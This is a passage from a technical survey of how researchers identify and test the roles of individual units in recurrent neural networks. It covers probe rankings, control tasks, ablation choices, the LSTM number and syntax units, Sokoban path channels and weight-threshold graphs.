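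The penalty determines how the weight of 2.20 is split between A and B. The L2 penalty is $1.10^2 + 1.10^2 \approx 2.4$ for an even split and $2.20^2 \approx 4.8$ if one unit has all the weight, so even a tiny L2 penalty produces an even split. The L1 penalty is 2.20 in both cases, so it doesn't determine the split. An elastic net includes the L2 term, so it also divides the weight evenly.

| Unit | Accuracy alone | Weight with all three units | Weight after removing B |
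|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1.10 | 2.20 |
| B | 90% | 1.10 | – |
| C | 85% | 1.73 | 1.73 |

C ranks first but never changes the probe's answer, because when C disagrees with A and B, their combined weight of 2.20 exceeds its 1.73. Either A or B alone would give the same 90 per cent as the whole probe. Removing B moves A to first place, although A itself has not changed. If there were ten identical copies of A, each would have a weight of 0.22 and might not make the list.

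The choice of penalty thus shapes the map. Sajjad and colleagues contrast the L1 penalty that led Radford and colleagues to a single sentiment unit with the L2 penalty that Lakretz and colleagues used to find syntax units in their agreement network. Scale matters as well, since a unit whose values vary half as much needs twice the weight to have the same effect. Sajjad and colleagues note that this variation differs strikingly between layers, and recommend rescaling every unit to the same mean and spread before training the probe. Rescaling does nothing about copies. (The information relay score, a later alternative, rates sets of units instead of single ones.)

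### Agreement between separately trained networks

If several networks trained from different starting points all develop a similar unit, the unit is probably not an accident of one training run. In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) used this idea to score units. They trained 18 LSTM models, each on 500,000 sentences from United Nations documents. Three models translated English into each of five languages (Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish), and three reproduced the English input. The researchers then ranked the 500 units in the top layer of each model's encoder.

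Let $x_i^m$ be the activity of unit $i$ in model $m$ over a text, and let $\rho$ be the correlation defined above, now between two units. Two of their scores are

$$\text{MaxCorr}(x_i^m) = \max_{j,\,m' \neq m} |\rho(x_i^m, x_j^{m'})|$$

$$\text{MinCorr}(x_i^m) = \min_{m' \neq m} \max_j |\rho(x_i^m, x_j^{m'})|$$

MaxCorr scores a unit by its best match in any other model. MinCorr finds the unit's best match in each of the other models and takes the lowest. A unit whose best matches in two other models are 0.9 and 0.2 gets 0.9 on MaxCorr and 0.2 on MinCorr. A second unit, with best matches of 0.6 and 0.6, gets 0.6 on both, so it ranks below the first unit on MaxCorr and above it on MinCorr.

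A third score, LinReg, measures how well a linear regression on all the units of another model predicts a unit's activity. It can rank a unit highly even when the other model spreads the same information over many units. The fourth method, SVCCA, ranks directions in the activity space, which are weighted combinations of units.

Bau and colleagues tested the rankings by setting units to zero while the model translated. In an English–Spanish model, erasing the top 50 units on any of the three unit scores lowered BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality out of 100, by 15 to 20 points, while erasing the bottom 50 lowered it by 2 to 3. This is stronger evidence than the probe accuracies in the table because it concerns the network's own output. Dalvi and colleagues found that erasing units in the order given by a part-of-speech or word-meaning probe damaged translation less than erasing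 them in the order given by a cross-network ranking.

The networks had much in common besides grammar. For eight of the ten units that MinCorr ranked highest in an English–Spanish model, the word's position in the sentence explained more than 60 per cent of the variation in the unit's value. LinReg tended to give high ranks to units whose values depended on which word the network had just read.

Grammar appeared further down the ranking. One unit in an English–Arabic model tended to be positive on present-tense verbs and negative on past-tense ones, including irregular forms such as "held". Units in the other translation models matched it with absolute correlations of up to 0.69, while the best match in the models that only copied English was 0.33. Copying a sentence requires little information about tense, so this difference suggests that training on translation made such a unit more likely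 to develop.

Bau and colleagues then tried to change translations by overwriting units. Overwriting only the best tense unit turned past into present in 67 per cent of cases and present into past in 49 per cent. When the change from past to present failed, it usually left the word with no tense. By overwriting five units for each property, they changed grammatical number in at most 37 per cent of cases and gender in at most 21 per cent. They suspect that more units represent number and gender.

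An agreement score does not show what a unit represents. A unit with a low score may still be important, since its network may do something useful in a way that no other network does. Because all 18 models were trained on United Nations documents, some shared units probably reflect regularities in that prose, such as the numbered items that open many of its sentences, for which Bau and colleagues found a unit.

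### Responses to step and sine inputs

All of this work concerns text. For sensor readings or prices there may be no labels and nothing for a reader to recognise. Engineers have long characterised unknown devices by feeding them simple signals, and Hasani, Amini and colleagues (2018), in *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks*, did the same with LSTM units. They took each unit out of a trained network, with its own input and recurrent weights, and gave it two inputs of length $T$:

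$$x_t = \begin{cases} 0 & t \le T/2 \\ 1 & t > T/2 \end{cases} \qquad\text{and}\qquad x_t = \sin(2\pi f t)$$

The step input gives two measures. The change in output is the final level minus the starting level, and the settling time is how long the output takes to come within a 90 per cent window of its final level. The sine wave gives the output's amplitude, its dominant frequency, and its correlation with the input, defined as $\sum_t (x_t-\bar x)(y_t-\bar y)$, where $x_t$ is the input and $y_t$ is the output. Settling time separates fast units from slow ones. Amplitude and change in output are supposed to identify the units that contribute most.

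Hasani and colleagues trained networks of 128 units on four tasks: recognising handwritten digits pixel by pixel, forecasting the S&P 500, forecasting carbon dioxide levels at Mauna Loa, and classifying protein structure. To check the scores, they removed units one at a time and measured the error. In the digit and carbon dioxide networks, removing units with large responses increased the error more. The pattern was weaker in the S&P 500 network, and in the protein network it made no difference which unit they removed.

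They count the protein result as a success because the scores had predicted equal contributions, but the amplitudes make this hard to accept. The average amplitude was 0.68 in the protein network and 0.73 in the digit network, with a wide spread in both, yet high amplitude went with greater damage only in the digit network. They also describe the protein network's units as the fastest, but by their own averages these units are the slowest, with a settling time of 7.96 against 5.62 to 6.96 in the other networks.

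Scoring each unit in isolation probably causes errors. In a layer of 128 units, 127 of each gate's 128 recurrent inputs come from other units. A unit that settles quickly on its own may hold a value for hundreds of steps in the network because other units keep its forget gate open. The scores seem most useful for a first sorting into fast and slow units. In a digit network with 64 units, those with short settling times reacted to the image almost at once, and the others reacted later.

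### A good probe is not a good ranking

A list of single units can miss much of what a network does. In *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema could not tell from individual units how the 15-unit GRU that learned arithmetic reached its answers. So they wrote down the intermediate results of two possible methods, keeping a running total or solving each bracket separately, and trained linear probes to predict them from all 15 units. On 5,000 problems with nine numbers, the predictions correlated with the running total at 0.95 and with the bracket results at 0.52. The network evidently did something close to keeping a running total, but because the probes used the whole state, this result does not show what any one unit contributed.

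They also warn that a probe for gates may need to be nonlinear, because the network uses gate values only after further nonlinear steps. Such a probe may pick up features that the network does not use but that can be recovered from the word vectors. Qian and colleagues obtained their high scores for gates with a linear probe, but similar caution applies because a gate's value depends directly on the current word.

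Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, make two objections to probe rankings. First, researchers usually evaluate a ranking by giving its top $k$ units to the probe that produced it and reporting the probe's accuracy, so high accuracy may reflect a good probe rather than a good ranking. Second, even a good probe ranking finds units that encode a property, which may not be the units that the network uses for it.

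To separate the ranking from the probe, they crossed them. Their main subject was a multilingual transformer with 768 units per layer, and they tested 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer. One ranking used the weights of a linear probe. Another came from a Gaussian probe, which assumes bell-shaped activations and adds whichever unit helps most at each step. The third, Probeless, used no probe and scored each unit by how far its average differs between labels:

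$$r_j = \sum_{z,z'} |q_j(z) - q_j(z')|$$

where $q_j(z)$ is the average value of unit $j$ over words with label $z$. They also tried each ranking in reverse and a random one.

In almost half of the combinations, every ranking beat the random one, which beat every reversed one, as one would hope. In the rest, one probe did better with a random or reversed ranking than the other probe did with its own. With few units, the linear probe did better with the Gaussian ranking than with the one made from its own weights.

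To address the second objection, Antverg and Belinkov shifted the values of the top-ranked units from the average for one label towards the average for another, and counted how often the model produced the same word in a different form, such as "made" for "makes". For Spanish grammatical number, in the last of the three layers tested, this happened 40 per cent of the time with 80 Probeless units, 23 per cent with 150 linear units and 16 per cent with 140 Gaussian units. The Gaussian method was generally the most accurate at probing but usually the worst at finding units that changed the output. The linear ranking did better than Probeless for English tense in the same layer, at 51 per cent against 46, though Probeless used half as many units.

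The example of units A, B and C suggests one reason for Probeless's success. The plural and singular averages differ by 1.6 for A and B and by 1.4 for C, so Probeless ranks A and B above C. It scores each unit separately, so having a copy does not lower a unit's score. The experiments were on transformers, but a probe's weights divide among copies in the same way in a recurrent layer.

### Controls for probes and rankings

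Testing a probe on held-out sentences rules out mere memorisation of the training sentences, but the probe may still have memorised individual words, because most words in the test sentences also occur in training. Testing it only on words that never appear in training rules this out too.

Control tasks measure the same problem without changing the data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random. "Dog" might become a preposition everywhere it occurs. These tags have no connection with grammar, so a probe can only get them right by recognising the word and remembering its tag. The selectivity of the probe is

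$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

They probed ELMo, a language model built from bidirectional LSTMs. A linear probe on its first layer scored 97.2 per cent on real tags and 71.2 on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of only 4.5. The second probe was 0.1 points more accurate on real tags, but it could have learned almost any labelling of the vocabulary. Reducing its hidden layer to ten units raised its selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy.

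*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents the method as a baseline for probes. However, a probe can have low selectivity because the representation contains the word, on which the random tags depend. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe reached 74.48 per cent on random tags, which made it look the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Hewitt and Liang had found a similar effect in ELMo, whose second layer was slightly less accurate (96.6 per cent) than the first but more selective (31.4), perhaps because the first layer makes words easier to identify. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly one can encode the labels given the representation, which does not require tuning the probe against a control task.

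Scores for units in recurrent networks also need a control for position. Bau and colleagues found many units that track how far into the sentence the network is. Such a unit will correlate with any property that is more common near the start, as subjects are in English. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes a suitable control, though for transformers. The control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so a probe that uses only position does equally well on the real and shuffled labels. All 50 of the paper's main probes beat this control.

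Comparing the top $k$ units with many random sets of $k$ units tests whether any $k$ units would do as well. Donnelly and Roegiest used random draws this way, and their results cast doubt on the sentiment unit's special status. Dalvi and colleagues compared the top units with the bottom units, which makes a ranking look better because random sets generally fall somewhere in between.

Finally, a researcher can delete what the probe found and train a new probe on what is left. If the new probe does as well as the first, the ranking found one copy of the information, but not the only one. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, did this with small transformers, Mambas, LSTMs and GRUs on three artificial tasks, removing the direction the probe had used. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy.

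## Testing a unit's role by switching it off

A name or a score is a guess about what a unit does. Ablation tests the guess: the researcher fixes a unit or a set of units at zero or at its mean over some body of text, runs the task again, and measures how much worse the network does. If $A(S)$ is the accuracy with the set $S$ fixed and $A(\varnothing)$ is the accuracy of the intact network, the damage is

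$$D(S) = A(\varnothing) - A(S)$$

In an LSTM, the researcher also has to decide which value to fix, and when. Fixing the hidden state $h$ at zero cuts the unit off from the others, but its cell state $c$ goes on changing and may still hold the stored value afterwards. Fixing $c$ at zero erases the stored value too. Fixing $h$ only at the word before a verb tests whether the network uses the unit's output there, while fixing it throughout the sentence also removes its effects on other units at every other word.

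Removing almost anything does some harm, so the damage needs a comparison. The usual one is to draw $B$ random sets of the same size, ablate each, and compute

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : D(R_b) \ge D(S)\}}{1 + B}$$

where $R_b$ is the $b$-th random set and the numerator counts the sets that do at least as much damage as $S$. With 1,000 random sets, $p$ cannot fall below about 0.001. Size is not the only thing worth matching. If $S$ consists of very active units and most other units are nearly silent, $S$ will beat the random sets whatever it represents.

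A unit's activity alone is a poor guide to what ablating it will show. In *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, Hawes and Nolan (2026) trained recurrent networks to move an agent along a track 200 units long and stop between positions 95 and 105 for a reward. On half the trials nothing marked the reward zone, so the network had to work out the agent's position from its speed. They then inactivated neurons and measured how far the most likely stopping place moved. Inactivating neurons with similar activity could have markedly different effects. Manipulating fewer than 2 per cent of neurons shifted the stopping place predictably when they were chosen by their measured effect, but a predictable shift took more neurons when they were chosen by their contribution to the network's main patterns of activity.

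### What to put in the unit's place

Zero is the easiest replacement value, but the unit may never take it. Suppose a unit's value $h$ is 0.9 for plural subjects and 0.8 for singular ones, and the network adds $40(h - 0.85)$ to its score for a plural verb, which gives +2 or −2. Other units add +1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, and the network chooses the plural verb if the total is positive. Fixing the unit at its mean of 0.85 leaves +1 and −1, so the network makes no mistakes and the unit appears dispensable. Fixing it at zero makes its contribution −34, so the network gets every plural sentence wrong and the unit appears essential.

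Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the two effects deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information about the input, while spoofing inserts false information or a combination of values that did not occur in training. To minimise spoofing, they replace a component with whichever constant does least damage on the task. They tested this in GPT-2 small, a transformer, on sentences where the model has to supply the right name. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1 per cent of the damage from zeroing and 33.0 per cent of the damage from using the mean. These percentages may not carry over to single units in an LSTM, because the components were attention heads and whole blocks, but they show how much of a measured effect can come from the choice of replacement.

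In image-recognition networks, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting units to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their mean. The mean can also be a value the unit never takes. For example, a unit that is always near +0.9 or −0.9 may have a mean of zero. Resampling avoids this by using the unit's value on some other input. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls this probably the most principled choice, because every inserted value occurs naturally. But a natural value can still be misleading, since a plural sentence may receive the value from a singular one.

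Repeating the test with a different replacement value is an easy precaution. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) used zero, the mean, and the value from an alternative input. With all three, ablating the neurons selected for a domain hurt performance in that domain more than ablating neurons selected for other domains. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) ran its main experiments with zero and repeated them with the mean.

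### How redundancy hides a unit

When two units hold copies of the same information, removing either may have no noticeable effect. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes a group of six neurons in a transformer that together support the choice of "an" before a vowel. With the rest of the relevant layers largely ablated, the study tested all 64 subsets of the six. Removing any one neuron left the model's predictions almost as close to the original as before, with a difference of 0.06 to 0.07, where 0 means identical. In another group, which copies words from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the same measure from 0.05 to 7.37.

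Researchers can test every subset only when the group of units is small. An LSTM with 1,300 units has 844,350 pairs and more than 365 million sets of three. Researchers therefore usually ablate units one at a time, rank them by how much damage each ablation does, and then remove the top few together. This method can miss redundant units, because two perfect copies may both rank near the bottom.

Ablation can also understate a unit's role when no other unit duplicates it. Suppose one unit adds 5 to the score of the right answer, and a later unit responds to it by subtracting 2. Ablating the first unit also removes the second unit's response, so the score falls by only 3. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found many such counterweights in four transformers that judge statements true or false. They argue that the counterweights are already active before ablation,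 which only removes their opposition, whereas earlier work had described networks as repairing themselves after ablation. When they varied the first component's signal gradually, 68 of the 81 downstream components they tested responded roughly in proportion.

Recurrent networks have redundancy in their connections too. In *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space*, Dräger (2026) removed selected couplings from plain recurrent networks trained to copy a sequence. Some networks lost little accuracy when certain couplings were removed, but other couplings were essential. The removable couplings varied with the task and between trained networks, so an ablation result from one network may not hold for others of the same design.

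### Units that matter for one label

The measure of performance can hide a unit's role as well. Xin, Lin and Yu (2019), in *What Part of the Neural Network Does This?*, studied an LSTM with a single layer of 50 units that finds names in text. It gives each word one of nine labels: the first or a later word in the name of a person, place, organisation or miscellaneous entity, or no name at all. If $W_{ij}$ is the output weight from unit $i$ to label $j$, the unit contributes $u_{ij} = W_{ij}h_i$ to that label's score at each word. Its sensitivity to the label is

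$$s_{ij} = \mathbb{E}(u_{ij} \mid \text{label } j \text{ predicted}) - \mathbb{E}(u_{ij} \mid \text{another label predicted})$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over words. Unit 10 had a sensitivity of 1.05 to the first word of a miscellaneous name and at most 0.18 to any other label. Unit 17 had high values for two labels, 1.17 for the first word of a place name and 1.29 for later words of a miscellaneous name. Unit 24 never exceeded 0.17.

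Xin and colleagues then zeroed units one after another, starting with those most sensitive to a chosen label, and repeated this for four labels. Accuracy on the chosen label fell much faster than on the others, while overall accuracy hardly changed. Overall accuracy barely reflects failure on a single name label because most words in ordinary text aren't part of a name. If a label applies to 2 per cent of words, mislabelling all of them lowers overall accuracy by at most 2 percentage points.

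Some units contributed to more than one label. Unit 38 ranked seventh for the first word of a place name and fourth for later words of an organisation's name. When units were switched off one by one in the order of the place-name ranking, accuracy on both labels dropped at unit 38.

Part of the result follows from the arithmetic, because sensitivity measures how much a unit adds to a label's score, and zeroing the unit removes that amount. If a unit adds 1.05 to one label and nothing to its rival, removing it multiplies the odds between them by $e^{-1.05}$, or about 0.35. The experiment also showed that the remaining units did not compensate for the loss. The other labels served as the control, which tests whether the damage is specific to one label. A comparison with random orderings would also have shown how much the ranking contributed.

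Xin and colleagues trained three more networks from different starting points. As expected, the units that carried a given label had different index numbers each time, but units sensitive to the first word of a certain kind of name generally also responded to the later words.

### The two number units

The most complete account of single units in an LSTM is by Lakretz and colleagues, who found their two number units by zeroing each of the network's 1,300 units in turn. They tested the network on sentences built from templates, with 600 for each combination of singular and plural nouns, and on sentences from real text. The network processed each sentence up to the verb, and a trial counted as correct if the network gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

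These are the percentages of correct answers for some of the tasks. A dash means that ablating the unit lowered accuracy by less than 10 per cent.

| Example | Subject, other noun | Intact | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the boys greet | plural | 100 | – | – |
| the boys openly and deliberately greet | plural | 99.3 | 79.2 | – |
| the boy openly and deliberately greets | singular | 98.7 | – | 82 |
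| the boys near the car greet | plural, singular | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| the boys near the cars greet | plural, plural | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| the boy near the cars greets | singular, plural | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| the boy near the car greets | singular, singular | 99.2 | – | – |
| the boys near the car kindly greet | plural, singular | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |
| the boy near the cars kindly greets | singular, plural | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |
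| Sentences from real text | mixed | 93.9 | 75.3 | – |

Unit 776 mattered only for plural subjects and unit 988 only for singular ones. Switching off any other unit did not consistently reduce accuracy to near chance in the hard cases, where the nouns differ in number. Lakretz and colleagues tested every unit, so the other 1,298 serve as the control. A drop of 44 percentage points over 600 sentences is far too large to be due to chance, even as the largest of 1,300 results.

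In tests on real text, removing unit 988 had no comparable effect, so a study that used only real text would have found the plural unit but missed unit 988, its singular counterpart.

To see how the units work, Lakretz and colleagues averaged each gate's value over all sentences of the same type. The averages follow the same pattern as the "boys near Pat" example, except that the input gate opens for the subject only if the subject has the unit's own grammatical number. Both units represent their own number with a negative cell state, which for unit 988 is below −1 by the time the verb is due. Their outgoing weights to singular and plural verbs form two separate groups, whose signs make the negative state favor the correct verb form.

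This pattern also helps explain why each ablation lowered accuracy on only half of the sentences. If the input gate of unit 988 stays shut for plural subjects, the unit probably has little to pass on in those sentences, so setting it to zero changes little. In singular sentences, setting it to zero removes the signal, and the zero may also resemble the unit's normal value for a plural subject. The ablation could therefore give the network a false plural signal as well as remove the singular one. However, accuracy fell to about 54 per cent rather than to near zero, so the ablation did not make the network consistently treat singular subjects as plural.

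### Short-range units and the easy sentences

Neither ablation affected "the boys greet", so the network must have another source of information about number. To look for it, Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the activity of all units except 776 and 988 when the subject appeared. They then applied it at each later word, using only sentences whose two nouns differed in number.

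The classifier worked well for a few words. At the second noun, its score dropped to zero on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, which means it got the order exactly backwards. The other units still encoded number, but they had switched to the number of the latest noun.

Ten units in the upper layer had separate outgoing weights for singular and plural verbs, as the two long-range units did. The subject's number could be read from each of the ten until another noun appeared. Ablating these ten together, or all twelve number units, reduced accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than ablating random sets of the same size (1,000 sets, $p < 0.01$ in every easy task). Ablating single units had not revealed this role because the units were redundant.

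The short-range units may also cause mistakes. Lakretz and colleagues observed that the long-range units almost always held the right number even when the network chose the wrong verb. They suggest that the short-range units, which follow the latest noun, sometimes outweigh the long-range ones, but they did not test this.

### The syntax unit and its weights

The long-range units depend on their gates opening and closing at the right time, so the network has to track where the subject's phrase begins and ends. Lakretz and colleagues looked for this signal with a regression that predicted depth, the number of grammatical phrases still open at each word. Depth tends to rise with position in the sentence, so they sampled 4,033 positions from 1,303 sentences so that the two were uncorrelated. All the units together predicted depth well, with an $R^2$ of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect.

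A few units had regression weights more than three standard deviations from the average. Ablating these units together did more damage than ablating most of 1,000 random sets of the same size, with $p$ below 0.001 for "the boy near the cars greets" and between 0.011 and 0.052 for four other tests. The evidence is weaker than for the number units. Only the first result would pass a correction for five tests, which would require $p$ below 0.01.

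One of these units, 1150, had an unusually clear pattern. Its cell state rose from the subject to the main verb and dropped sharply right after it. The same pattern appeared when another verb came between the two, and in a sentence with two extra nouns and two extra verbs. The unit therefore tracks the link between the subject and its own verb rather than reacting to the first verb.

A unit's connections suggest what the network uses it for. Lakretz and colleagues took the recurrent weights into the input and forget gates of both number units and multiplied each by the sending unit's maximum activity. They then expressed each result as a z-score, the number of standard deviations from the average.

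| Connection from unit 1150 | To plural unit 776 | To singular unit 988 |
|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | 8.1 | 11.2 |
| Input gate | −16.2 | −7.2 |

They treated values beyond ±3 as outliers, and these are far beyond that. If the −16.2 was calculated relative to the 650 recurrent weights into that gate, this one connection accounts for about 40 per cent of those weights' total variance.

The signs of unit 1150's weights are consistent with it controlling when a number unit keeps or replaces its value. Suppose unit 1150 has a hidden state of 0.7 between subject and verb, and its weights are +5 to a number unit's forget gate and −5 to its input gate. Ignoring all other inputs, the forget gate is $\sigma(3.5) = 0.97$ and the input gate is $\sigma(-3.5) = 0.03$, so the number unit keeps most of its value and the second noun has little effect on it. When unit 1150 falls to −0.7 after the verb,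 the two gates swap values and the number unit can store the number of a new subject. Lakretz and colleagues call these signals a "remember flag" and an "update flag".

The two number units also have positive weights to each other's input and forget gates. Both units are negative while they store a number, so each pushes the other's gates towards closed. This mutual inhibition should help the network settle on one number.

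But when Lakretz and colleagues ablated the units one at a time, only removing the number units, 776 and 988, consistently reduced accuracy on the hard cases to chance. If unit 1150 alone controlled when the number units hold their values, removing it should have been about as harmful. Other inputs must keep the gates roughly right when unit 1150 is missing. The weights show a strong route from unit 1150 to the number units, but they don't rule out others.

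### Replications and a predicted failure

Lakretz and colleagues report that their key findings also held for networks with other random starting points and training settings. A follow-up by several of the same researchers, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, tested this more thoroughly on 20 Italian LSTMs of the same size, 19 of which the researchers trained themselves. They ranked each network's units by the damage from removing each one alone, then removed the top one, the top two, and so on up to ten.

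When a singular noun came between a plural subject and its verb, every network's accuracy fell to chance before four units had been switched off. The average network reached chance after two, which is less than 0.2 per cent of its units. Switching off more took accuracy below 50 per cent, because each network tended to choose the singular verb without its number units. A score near 50 per cent therefore may not mean a complete loss of information, since a default preference can push accuracy in either direction.

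In 19 of the 20 networks, the unit that mattered most had the same gate pattern as in the English network. But seven networks used one unit for both singular and plural, with negative values for singular and positive values for plural, while the English network had a separate unit for each. Gender agreement, such as between a noun and a later adjective, also depended on very few units, and removing three brought accuracy close to chance.

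The follow-up used the unit map to predict a new kind of error. In "The boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters", the network has to hold the number of "farmer" until "watches" while still holding the number of "boy" for "knows". If "boy" occupies the few long-range units, "farmer" has only the short-range units, which will switch to the number of "fathers". The network should therefore get "knows" right but fail on "watches".

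The network did fail as predicted, making systematic errors that put its accuracy on the inner verb below chance. Italian speakers also made more mistakes on inner verbs than on outer ones, but they stayed above chance. This prediction is some of the best evidence for the number units, because it concerned sentences that had not been used to find them.

### Path channels in a network that plays Sokoban

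These networks all process language, but two groups have used probes to read planned moves from a recurrent network that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle game, the player can push boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found that probes reading the values at a single square predicted that square's future nearly as well as probes reading the surrounding 3 × 3 patch. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with more than 90 per cent accuracy. In both studies, altering the activity that the probes read changed what the network did.

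In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then found the plan by looking at the network's channels, without using probes. The network is a convolutional LSTM with about 1.29 million weights. It has three layers of 32 channels each, and it runs the layers three times for each move. A channel is a grid of values, one for each square of the 10 × 10 board.

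A channel is therefore a group of 100 units that share the same weights, stored in small grids called kernels. The recurrent connections use 3 × 3 kernels, so each value depends on the neighbouring squares, and the same kernel applies at every square of the board. All 100 units do the same job in different places, so one label can cover them all and 96 labels can describe 9,600 hidden-state values. Units in an ordinary LSTM don't share weights in this way, so a finding about unit 776 doesn't automatically apply to unit 777.

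Taufeeque and colleagues inspected every channel by hand and sorted them into groups:

| Group | Channels | What high values mark |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Squares from which a box will move in the channel's direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | Squares from which the player will move in the channel's direction |
| Combined paths | 29 | Planned movement in two or more directions |
| Next action, local | 4 | The player's next move, at the player's square |
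| Next action, whole board | 4 | The player's next move, at every square |
| Objects | 8 | Mainly targets, in some cases boxes or the player |
| No label | 21 | Nothing the researchers could identify |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. Some of these represent moves up to about ten steps ahead, and others, the long-term channels, represent later moves. This lets the network plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions, because a long-term channel stores the second move until the first is over.

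To check the labels, the researchers predicted each channel's values from the objects on the board and the agent's later moves. The average correlation was 0.66 for box-movement channels, 0.51 for agent-movement channels, 0.48 for combined-path channels and 0.40 for unlabelled channels, so the last two groups are not sharply separated. The values are also shifted by up to two squares from the places they refer to, and the researchers had to correct this before the pictures made sense.

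### Which interventions confirmed the plan

At each step, the researchers erased only a channel's previous value and let the network compute a new one from the board and the other channels. This removes the channel's memory but keeps its new value closer to the normal range than holding it at zero would. Erasing the memory of all 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, while erasing that of the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. To compare groups of equal size, the researchers also erased the memory of 37 randomly chosen path channels, which still reduced the share by 41.3 per cent.

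They then edited channels to make the agent choose a different move, and counted a success if at least one alternative worked. Over 10,000 moves, editing the box-movement channels succeeded 86.3 per cent of the time, and editing the agent-movement channels 53.2 per cent. The earlier probes had scored 82.5 and 20.7 per cent. The margins of error are 2 to 2.5 percentage points, so the improvement is slight for boxes but large for the agent. The researchers think the probes also gave weight to channels that only correlated with the plan. The whole-board next-action channels scored 99.7 per cent, which is less surprising because they feed directly into the choice of move.

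The memory works differently from that of Lakretz and colleagues' number units. Replacing the previous cell state with its mean reduced performance by only 21 per cent, and replacing the forget gate with its mean reduced it by less than 3 per cent. When the hidden state $h$ was replaced with its mean, the network solved no levels. Most of the plan therefore passes from step to step through $h$ and the recurrent kernels rather than through each unit's own cell state.

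The kernels also build the plan. First, the kernels that take the board as input activate squares next to boxes and targets. Other kernels then extend the path one square at a time. If the box-right channel is active at one square, a kernel with a large weight from the left-hand neighbour activates the next square to the right. A mirror-image kernel extends the path backwards from the target. Weaker kernels pass activity from one direction's channel to another's, so a path turns mainly when it cannot go straight on. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which the same kernels carry back along the path until a dead end disappears and an alternative path can replace it.

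When two routes compete, kernels between the short-term channels for different directions let the stronger route suppress the other. The researchers built a level with two equally good routes and zeroed the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels, and both routes then stayed active. They also tested the retreat from dead ends, using moves from 512 levels. Wherever a planned step was fading next to a negative square, they made the negative value positive. This stopped the fading in 85.1 per cent of cases in long-term channels and 48.9 per cent in short-term ones. The short-term figure is probably lower because negative values in those channels have other uses, including the competition between routes.

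Another test addressed a failure on boards much larger than those in training, where the path faded before it reached its goal. Multiplying the recurrent kernels' weights by 1.2 let the network solve zigzag levels of up to 25 × 25 squares, when it had failed above 15 × 15 before. Multiplying them by much more made the activity chaotic.

The researchers looked for the same structure in four more networks, trained from different starting points. An automatic method labelled channels that predicted a particular kind of move almost perfectly, and found 28 to 36 of them in each network. All four networks had kernels that extend paths forwards and backwards, and most showed clear competition between directions. The automatic labels agreed only moderately with the manual ones on the original network, so the counts are approximate. The agent sometimes saves steps by pushing one box part of the way,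 moving another, and then returning to the first. The researchers do not know what determines when it switches.

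## Graphs of the strongest connections

Ablation shows how much a network depends on a unit, but not which other units it works through. The weights partly show this. Lakretz and colleagues traced the syntax unit's influence through a few outlying weights to the gates of the number units. They could do this because they already knew which units to examine. Without that knowledge, a researcher would have to search 422,500 weights in each recurrent matrix of a 650-unit layer. A weight-threshold graph shows only the strongest of them. Each unit is a node, and a line, or edge, joins two units if the weight between them passes a chosen cutoff.

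### From a matrix to a drawing

A plain recurrent network has one recurrent matrix to draw, $U$, while an LSTM has four. Adding up the absolute values of the four matrices gives a single graph, but it hides whether an edge affects what a unit stores or how long the unit keeps it, so separate graphs are easier to interpret. PyTorch stores the four matrices as one array of 2,600 rows and 650 columns, which the researcher has to split before drawing either kind of graph.

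$U_{jk}$ is the weight from unit $k$ to unit $j$, so each column holds a unit's outgoing weights and each row its incoming weights. Much graph software assumes the opposite, and every arrow will point the wrong way unless the researcher transposes the matrix. Some studies ignore direction. Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases*, took the absolute recurrent weights of trained networks, removed self-connections, kept the strongest 10 per cent and treated them as undirected links. This suits many standard graph statistics, but a unit that acts on many others then looks the same as a unit that many others act on.

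Taking absolute values also discards the signs. A researcher who wants to know whether units reinforce or oppose each other has to choose edges by absolute value but keep each edge's sign, usually shown as a colour.

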